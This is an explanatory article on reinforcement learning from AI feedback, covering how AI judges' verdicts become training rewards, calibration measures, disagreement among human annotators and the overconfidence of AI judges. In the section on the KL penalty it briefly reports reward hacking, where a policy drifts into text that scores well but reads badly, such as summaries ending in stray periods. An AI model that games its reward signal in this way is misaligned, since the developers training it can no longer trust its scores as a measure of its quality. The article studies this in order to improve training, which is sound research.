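# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: overconfident judges, calibration, and how far it can replace human feedback

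## How an AI judge's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another language model's decisions about which answers are better. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT, in which people make those decisions. The deciding model is called an AI judge, and it is prompted or trained to compare or score answers. Anthropic introduced RLAIF in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI. Much of its appeal is its low cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a judge's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

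AI judges often assign near-certainty to comparisons that people disagree about or that the judge gets wrong. How much harm this does depends on how training uses the judge's number.

RLHF and RLAIF both belong to post-training, the stages that turn a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Both methods do the preference training, which deals with tone, helpfulness and other qualities that nobody can write down as a rule.

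### One prompt, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replies that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer.

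In RLHF, that choice enters a three-stage pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers to get a starting model. They then sample pairs of answers and ask people to choose between them, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Each choice becomes a preference label, a record of which answer is better, and the labels are used to train a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number per answer. In the final stage, the policy, which is the model in training, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

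RLAIF changes only who supplies the label. Developers put the question and both answers into a prompt, ask the AI judge which answer is better, and store its verdict in place of the user's choice. They then train the reward model and run reinforcement learning as before. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the probability that an AI prefers answer A to answer B replaces the probability that a human does. Any systematic difference between those two probabilities carries over into the reward model and the model trained with it.

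The user's choice is a hard label, 0 or 1. An AI judge can also give a soft label, such as 0.7, meaning a 70 percent probability that one answer is better. A soft label's effect on training depends on the formula that links probabilities to rewards.

### From labels to rewards

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and originally described paired comparisons in statistics. It gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that

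$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards, the reward margin, has any effect. Add 10 to both and the probability stays put. Equal rewards give 0.5, and the margin grows quickly as the probability nears 1:

| Probability that A beats B | Reward margin |
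|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

Training fits the rewards to the labels with a cross-entropy loss. Write $q$ for the label, the probability that A is better, and $P$ for the reward model's own probability, σ(r_A − r_B). The loss on one pair is

$$L = -\big[\,q \log P + (1-q)\log(1-P)\,\big].$$

The loss is lowest where $P = q$, so a soft label of 0.7 pulls the margin towards 0.85 and a label of 0.95 pulls it towards 2.94. With a hard label, the second term vanishes and the loss becomes −log σ(r_w − r_l), where $w$ marks the preferred answer and $l$ the rejected one. No finite margin minimises this loss, because a larger margin always lowers it further. In practice, the other pairs in the dataset and early stopping limit the margin. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data.

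Hard labels from many people can still reflect doubt. If seven in ten annotators choose A on similar pairs, the ones and zeros pull the reward model towards 0.7, even though no one stated a probability. A single AI judge that chooses A every time produces ten ones, which pull the reward model towards 1.

### From rewards to a policy

The reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy π that maximises

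$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy writes, and π_ref the starting model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift counts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-reward answers.

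Without a large enough penalty, a policy can drift into text that scores well but reads badly, which is called reward hacking. Lee and colleagues, who weighted the penalty at 0.05 and the reward at 0.95, may have seen a mild case. Their trained policies often ended summaries with stray periods and spaces, which the researchers removed with a program before human raters saw the text.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The odds of answer A over answer B therefore change by a factor of exp(margin/β). With β at 0.5, a margin of 0.85 multiplies the odds by about 5, and a margin of 2.94 multiplies them by 361. A more confident judge produces a larger margin, and the odds grow exponentially with the margin, though real training stops well short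 of the exact solution.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the reward model altogether. Solve it for the reward and the result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Bradley–Terry needs nothing but that difference. Putting it into the hard-label loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

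$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. The update is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order and shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows, but it never reaches zero.

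### Three routes from judge to policy

The method closest to RLHF uses the judge's verdicts to train a reward model. Lee and colleagues prompted their judge with instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing line for the verdict. They used the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" (a token is the unit of text a model produces, here a single digit) instead of having it write out a verdict. They rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one and trained the reward model on the resulting soft labels, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

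They also ran every pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and averaged the results because the order affects the verdict. On summaries, their smallest judge favoured the same position both times in 56 percent of pairs, and their largest in 18 percent. Averaging corrects this bias but makes a label of 0.5 ambiguous, since it can come from a judge that gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first or from one that cannot tell the answers apart.

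In this approach, the judge runs only before reinforcement learning begins, so developers can use a large one. However, the reward model is trained on the starting model's answers, and the policy's answers become less like those as training proceeds. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Retraining the reward model on newer answers fixes the problem but takes time.

Developers can also train on the labels directly with DPO, which is simpler because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training. The standard DPO loss needs one response marked as preferred and the other as rejected, so the developer first has to round the judge's probability to 0 or 1, which turns 0.51 and 0.99 into the same label.

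The remaining route does away with stored labels. During reinforcement learning, the judge itself scores each answer that the policy writes, and the score serves as the reward. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF. It uses pointwise judging, which scores one answer on a scale, in place of pairwise judging, which chooses between two. Their prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10, where for summaries 1 means awful and 10 means perfect. They take the probability of each of the ten possible ratings and compute the weighted average

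$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x),$$

which they then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge puts 0.2 on a rating of 7, 0.5 on 8 and 0.3 on 9, the score is 8.1, or about 0.58 after a linear rescaling.

Direct scoring avoids staleness because it uses no separate reward model. It requires a call to the judge for every answer the policy writes, and Lee and colleagues switched to their smallest judge for these runs to save computation. The reward also means something different from a reward model's. Answers scoring 8.1 and 6.1 receive rewards 0.44 apart, but nothing in the procedure ties that gap to the chance that a person would prefer the first. Averaging also hides the judge's uncertainty, since a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 10 gives 5.5, the same as one that splits it evenly between 5 and 6.

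### Reading a probability from a judge

Lee and colleagues' method needs the model's token probabilities, which many providers no longer reveal. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. That leaves OpenAI's GPT as the only one of the three families where anyone can compare the methods across several releases.

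The alternative that works with any model is to ask the judge which answer is better and how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Researchers long advised against this because stated confidence tended to be high and to cluster at a few round values. Hsiao finds that this advice is outdated. Using four flagship GPT models as judges of summaries, Hsiao compared stated confidence with G-Eval, a method that averages a rating over token probabilities much as direct RLAIF does. On the GPT-5 generation, stated confidence performed better than G-Eval on the criteria where expert raters agreed least. The prompt that produced this result warned the model about overconfidence and made it argue both sides first. Hsiao tested only pointwise judging, so the result is indirect evidence at best for the pairwise labels that train most reward models.

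One can also ask the judge the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and use the share of votes for an answer as its probability, so seven votes out of ten for answer A give 0.7. Wagner and Abend (2025) note in *Express Your Doubts* that repeated sampling often gives a fair approximation of token probabilities that a provider keeps hidden. The estimate is coarse, since with ten votes the standard error on 0.7 is about 0.14, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time gives the wrong answer a probability of 1.0. When the judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict, the votes also reflect how much that reasoning varies between runs, which token probabilities from a single run do not. But Lee and colleagues found that agreement with human preferences fell when they averaged labels over several sampled lines of reasoning.

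Some methods mix these approaches. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one variant takes a weighted average over the digits a model might write as its stated confidence, and another averages the stated confidence over all the runs that reached the majority answer.

Wagner and Abend think a model's token probabilities should not be read as its confidence that an answer is correct. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, someone predicting each toss will be right most often by always saying heads. A model trained to give the best answer should likewise put nearly all its probability on its best guess, even when that guess is only 60 percent likely to be right. On this view, a token probability of 0.95 on such a guess is not a mistake, because it does not estimate the chance of being correct. They think the sound method is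 to ask the model for that chance directly, though they concede that models often give poor estimates.

The argument is a good reason to expect high token probabilities from judges, but it doesn't make those probabilities safe to train on. The cross-entropy loss treats 0.95 as the probability that one answer is better than the other, regardless of what the number represents in the judge.

### Calibration

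A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70 percent of the verdicts it gives at 70 percent are correct. It is overconfident if its probabilities are closer to 0 or 100 percent than those frequencies warrant. Calibration also depends on how the probabilities are read from the judge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated probabilities in its written answers, or the reverse.

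The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping verdicts with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a judge compares 100 pairs, gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 every time, and is right on 70, all its verdicts fall into one group and the ECE is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the 70 right verdicts adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total and each of the 30 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average over all 100 is 0.2725. If the judge had stated 0.70 every time, the average would have been 0.21. The difference, 0.0625, is the square of the 0.25 calibration gap.

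The other 0.21 is there because the judge's confidence does not separate the 30 wrong verdicts from the 70 correct ones. A judge with the same 70 correct verdicts could do better by assigning 0.90 confidence to 50 pairs where it is right 45 times, and 0.50 to the other 50, where it is right 25 times.

| Stated probability | Correct verdicts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on all 100 pairs | 70 | 0.25 | 0.2725 |
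| 0.70 on all 100 pairs | 70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 on 50 pairs, 0.50 on 50 | 45 + 25 | 0 | 0.17 |

Accuracy is identical in all three rows, and ECE cannot separate the last two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that anyone can push ECE towards zero by always predicting the overall accuracy, and that its value changes with the choice of groups. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a judge minimises it by reporting the true frequencies. But it mixes calibration with skill, so a low score doesn't show which of the two a judge has. It makes sense to look at both ECE and the Brier score.

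### Calibrated to what?

Everything above assumes that a verdict is either right or wrong. That holds for the question about South Africa's president, where one of the two names was out of date. But whether GPT-4's advice to check a recent source improved the answer is a matter of taste. A judge can be calibrated to either of two targets. The first is correctness, the probability that the chosen answer is better by some standard independent of anyone's opinion. The second is the human share, the proportion of people who prefer that answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the human share, defining the judge's target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer over the other.

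The choice can turn an overconfident judge into an underconfident one. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A on each of 100 pairs, and the judge picks A with 0.95 confidence every time. The judge agrees with the majority vote all 100 times, so by that standard its confidence is slightly too low. It agrees with one randomly chosen person per pair about 70 times, which gives the same 0.25 gap as before. The judge in the table could therefore have made 30 outright mistakes, or it could have made none and ignored a steady disagreement among people. ECE and the Brier score are the same in either case.

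Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the problem on real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used a dataset of sentence pairs that its makers had selected for borderline agreement. For each pair, 100 people had voted on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hypothetical predictor that exactly reproduces the human vote split always agrees with the majority, but its average confidence is only about 0.75, so its ECE against the majority label is 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier, scored better, at 0.14. Softening RoBERTa's probabilities with a standard correction cut its ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote split only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. A low ECE against majority labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge reflects how people's votes split.

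Wagner and Abend object that the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true, and they accuse Baan and colleagues of confusing the two. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a well-informed model should not give the idea a 10 percent chance. The criticism seems too strong for tasks like the sentence pairs, where careful annotators keep disagreeing and there may be no correct answer beyond their judgments, but it holds for questions like the one about the president.

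The two targets can coincide, and one can check whether they do. In the worked example in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), the votes on a four-option question split 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Those shares are calibrated probabilities of correctness only if, across all questions with that split, the leading option is correct 60 percent of the time, the second 20 percent, and the other two 10 percent each. Much research on judges skips this check and treats human verdicts as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does so openly, assuming that disagreement is absent or already settled. It acknowledges that where people differ systematically, the target may have to be a distribution over their judgements.

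Standard RLHF trains the reward model to predict the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Rafailov and colleagues introduce Bradley–Terry as a model of the human preference distribution, so a reward margin of 0.85 between two answers corresponds to a 70–30 split among people. A judge calibrated to correctness would often give a different number for the same pair. If one answer contains an error that most readers miss, 70% of people may prefer it, while a well-informed judge would give it a near-zero chance of being the better answer. The reward model will learn whichever number it is trained on.

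## How human preference labels differ from AI labels

A human preference label records which of two answers one person chose on one occasion. Most preference training treats that choice as a random draw from a population, an assumption that *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. If a share $p$ of people would prefer answer A, an annotator picks A with probability $p$. When $p$ is 0.7, about three labels in ten favour B even if no annotator makes a mistake.

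Annotators also get tired, or lack the knowledge that a question needs. Liu and colleagues model a careless label as a coin flip. If an annotator reads a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, then

$$P(\text{label A}) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and half the labels are careless, this comes to 0.6, and the matching reward margin drops from 0.85 to 0.41. Such carelessness weakens the signal but never reverses it. It is also hard to spot, because careful annotators who split 60–40 produce the same mix of labels. Disagreement with an expert doesn't prove that an annotator was careless, since the expert may have different tastes, so Liu and colleagues propose checking whether each annotator's own labels are consistent.

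No draw from a population lies behind an AI judge's label, and a second request usually returns the same verdict.

### Where people disagree, and why

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose makers had published only aggregated labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing an answer or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

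In 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The standard release of HelpSteer2 omits the most disputed pairs, so developers who train on it see less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

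Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs by hand and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which they preferred. Formatting divided annotators in 20 percent of the MultiPref sample and 32 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. About a fifth of the contested pairs had ambiguous prompts, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which one model answered by describing itself as a server and another by showing a command prompt. In another fifth of the MultiPref pairs, both models refused, and annotators disagreed about how a model should decline.

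Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste, and that treating the minority vote as noise is a mistake. But they also found that errors and hallucinations played a part in 14 percent of the MultiPref sample and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, and on those pairs some annotators may just have missed the error.

The amount of disagreement also depends on how a study counts ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63 percent of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie while the other picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Binary labels don't allow ties, so an annotator who sees no real difference still has to pick an answer.

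People who choose different winners often agree about the answers' individual qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to choose between answers and to say which answer had more of some quality, such as detail or clarity. On 21 cases picked because AI judges disagreed about them, pairs of raters agreed on the winner 57.6 percent of the time and on individual qualities 92.8 percent of the time. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the necklace example, where everyone can see that one answer is longer but people differ on whether that is good.

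### Judges and reward models both pick winners

Zhang and colleagues want an AI judge to declare a tie when people disagree about which answer is better. They used a common comparison prompt to have a judge compare pairs of answers with different levels of human agreement, and recorded how often it picked a winner. They also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's aggregated human scores and measured the difference between its rewards for the two answers on the annotators' five-point scale.

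| How the annotators voted | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 | Reward gap of human-trained model, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73% | 65% | 1.57 |
| Mostly called a tie | 43% | 52% | 0.86 |
| Favoured opposite answers | 74% | 57% | 1.22 |
| Significantly favoured opposite answers | 76% | 65% | 1.34 |

The judge picked a winner at least as often on the pairs people disagreed on most as on the pairs they agreed on. This doesn't prove that the judge is overconfident. If 70 percent of people prefer A, a judge that has to choose should pick A, and the table doesn't show what probability it would have assigned to that choice. But the verdict alone doesn't show whether people agreed or were divided.

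The judge's picks on contested pairs also followed a pattern. When one model complied with a sensitive request and another refused, the compliant answer won 68 percent of the time and lost 18 percent. Refusals that suggested professional help mostly won, while those that flatly stated an inability to help mostly lost. On ambiguous prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant. A company might reasonably want its model to ask, but training on this judge's scores would discourage the model from doing so.

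The reward gaps in the last column are troubling because no AI judge contributed to them. A reward model trained only on human scores separated the two answers by 1.34 points where people strongly disagreed, almost as much as the 1.57 points where they agreed. One cause is reducing votes to a majority label. A 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote both become a 1, so the reward model is trained as if they were the same.

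Zhang and colleagues found that training a reward model on every annotator's vote made it more cautious overall, but not about contested pairs in particular. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, once on majority labels and once on all the individual labels. With all the votes, the average probability that the model gave its favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The researchers also tested whether a small reward margin could be used to detect disagreement. They scored this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, so that guessing gives 0.5. The majority-trained model scored 0.458 and the all-votes model 0.438, so neither did better than guessing.

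Their remedy is a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a mean reward μ and a spread σ in place of a single number. The difference between two answers' rewards then follows a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \mu_A-\mu_B, \qquad \text{variance } \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where ρ allows for the fact that people tend to rate similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from there up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and spreads until these regions hold about the same shares as the annotators' votes.

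If two answers, A and B, have equal means, ρ is zero and both spreads are 0.3, the model predicts that 76 percent of people will call a tie. If both spreads are 2, it predicts that 14 percent will call a tie, and that about 30 percent will significantly prefer A and about 30 percent B. A standard reward model gives a margin of zero in both cases.

On MultiPref, this model picked the human favourite about as often as the majority-trained one (66.4 percent against 66.3) and raised the AUROC for detecting contested pairs from 0.458 to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts the whole distribution of five-point scores reached 0.648, but its accuracy was about two points lower. Even with these gains, a detector that ranks a contested pair above an agreed one only 60 to 65 percent of the time will miss many contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues used it to find divisive prompts in a benchmark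 and left training a policy on such rewards to future work.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected far more votes per pair, with 25 human labels on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Annotators disagreed widely on many of the pairs. Scores from reward models and AI judges correlated less strongly with average human ratings on disputed pairs and on pairs of similar quality. Some of that drop would occur with any scorer, because correlations shrink when the items being compared are close in quality. The result is still consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that AI scores are least informative about human preferences where people disagree.

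### Scattered errors and shared bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise is error that varies from label to label, and bias is error that goes in the same direction each time.

Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a short answer A to a long answer B. A single human label goes against the majority 30 percent of the time, the majority of five labels about 16 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 2 percent. Now suppose an AI judge favours B because it is longer. If asked 25 times, it picks B every time. These labels contain no disagreement that would reveal the bias, and since length is easy to detect, the reward model learns to reward it on other prompts too.

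AI judges often favor the same things people do, but more strongly. *DSArena* (2026) compares AI agents that carry out data analyses. In 500 comparisons, people chose the agent that had made more tool calls 60.6 percent of the time, while three AI judges did so 67.9 percent of the time on average. For the agent that had generated more files, the figures were 64.9 and 71.7 percent. People gave more weight than the judges did to speed and clear charts. The human and AI rankings of the agents matched only loosely.

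Cao and colleagues' work suggests that these leanings come partly from how heavily each judge weighs different qualities. They had 21 AI judges choose winners on about 50,000 pairs and compare the answers on 87 qualities. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 86 percent of the quality comparisons. Nineteen judges split 8–11 over two home-workout plans, though all of them found plan B more specific and nearly all found plan A more insightful. The researchers then estimated how much each quality counted in each judge's choices. These weights barely changed when they were re-estimated on a different half of the data, but they differed a good deal between judges. So a judge applies roughly one set of priorities to every pair, while a crowd of annotators brings many. Differing priorities don't explain all the disagreement, because judges who chose different winners agreed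 on which answer was more factually accurate only 64 percent of the time.

One can put a number on how little repetition helps. If $k$ votes have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same judges the same questions repeatedly, with some randomness in the output. On a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs, the errors of Qwen3 judges had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, and those of MiniMax judges 0.66 to 0.71. At 0.95, ten votes are worth about 1.05 independent ones. At 0.7, they are worth 1.4.

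Using different models helps only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven companies on sentence pairs with 100 human votes each, counting a verdict as an error when it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Ten human labels on the same material were worth between 4 and 5.8. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved the verdicts.

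All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they matched the human majority on 91 percent of those. A developer who used the judges' vote share as a soft label would therefore give these items 1.0, when the label should be about 0.91. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Some of these "errors" are surely defensible minority readings, since people also split on many of the sentence pairs. But Kohli found about two effective votes on RewardBench too, where each answer pair has a fixed correct choice.

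*LLMAdBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. Five of its eight AI judges, from five different companies, agreed more with one another than with the other three. One small judge trained on human preferences predicted human choices better than a majority vote of all eight, so a modest number of human labels can provide information that additional AI judges do not.

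Human labels have low bias only relative to AI labels, though. Annotators as a group tend to favour longer answers, and collecting more labels from the same group won't remove that preference. Whether it counts as a bias depends on whose preferences the developer wants the model to follow.

### What "agrees with humans" measures

Developers usually justify an AI judge by reporting that it agrees with people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much that agreement depends on who the people are. Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rate the 1,600 machine-written news summaries in the SummEval dataset. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

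The crowdworkers agreed with each other, so carelessness doesn't explain their ratings. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, which random labels could not produce. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. From the smallest judge to one 64 times its size, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

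The expert and crowd panels seem to have rated different things. The system that wrote a summary explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings and about 1 percent in the crowd's. The article being summarised explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowd's ratings. Variation between articles is no use for preference training, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the reward margin.

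Narayanan doesn't establish why the panels diverged. They differed in procedure as well as expertise, because the experts saw one another's scores before a second round. The study also covers one dataset and one family of judges, so the gap may be unusually wide. Still, it shows that developers can't tell from a panel's internal consistency, the usual check on human labels, whether the panel measures what they care about.

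Comparing a judge with a pooled label, such as the majority vote or median of several people's labels, can also mislead. Where people split 70–30, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite matches the pooled label every time, while two people chosen at random agree only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The judge appears to beat humans by 42 points only because it is compared with a label that pooling has stripped of disagreement, while the people are compared with each other.

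In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two annotators agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive in 56 percent of pairs, while an AI judge matched the human majority in 72 percent. If two people agree 56 percent of the time on a two-way choice, the average person can side with the population's majority up to 67 percent of the time, so the judge's lead may be nearer 5 points than 16. The lead held up in a fairer test, in which the researchers left out one annotator at a time. In 84 percent of comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the omitted annotator did.

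*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges' lead over human raters in software engineering mostly disappeared when the humans were also compared with a median rating. The researchers reanalysed human and AI ratings of code summaries, commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change) and code readability, measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the commit messages that divided raters most, GPT-4's ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change scored 0.63 against the median human rating, while the human raters scored only 0.40 against one another. When each human rater was compared with the median of the other five, the human score rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 kept a small advantage when it was compared with each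 human rater individually.

Selecting contested items exaggerates how well an AI judge does against human raters. If researchers choose the items on which certain raters disagree, those raters will have low agreement by construction, while a judge that played no part in the selection is not penalized in this way. To test this, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place. On contested code summaries, that rater appeared to beat the other humans by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, about the same as the 0.43 by which GPT-4-turbo had appeared to beat them.

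Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion, although the shortfall on readability could be due to chance. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the older judges in at most four of nine comparisons. In judging how well a commit message describes the change itself, GPT-4 scored 0.41, Opus 4.8 scored 0.54, and a human rater measured the same way scored 0.65.

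## When AI judges give extreme scores, and why

The evidence only partly supports AI judges' reputation for scoring more extremely than people do. When a judge gives a probability or states its confidence, that number is usually much higher than its accuracy, especially when it has to pick the better of two answers. But judges don't generally lean towards the ends of the scale when rating an answer's quality, and several use a narrower range than people do.

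### Confidence in pairwise verdicts

The widest set of measurements comes from *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on JudgeBench. This benchmark has 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other has a subtle error, so the right verdict doesn't depend on taste.

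The researchers took each judge's confidence from a stated figure between 0 and 100 and from its votes over ten runs, and for eight of the models from token probabilities as well. Nine of the judges show the pattern:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | – |
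| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 | 67 | 66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

The ECE figures are in percentage points, and the accuracy is for the runs with stated confidence. A judge that stated 50 percent confidence on every pair would get a Brier score of 0.25 regardless of its accuracy. Ten of the 14 models did worse, including GPT-4.1 at 0.29 and GPT-4o at 0.40. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact levels may not hold for current ones.

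Six of the judges chose the correct answer less than half the time. Guessing between two answers gives about 50 percent, and over 350 pairs luck rarely shifts that by more than five or six points. Guessing could explain GPT-4o's score, but not Mistral-Nemo's 20 percent. Tian and colleagues don't explain the low figures. They may have given credit only when a judge picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation, in which case a judge that guesses would get 25 percent and one that always picks the first answer would get zero. They may also have counted unreadable replies as errors. Or weak judges may really prefer a polished answer with a mistake in it.

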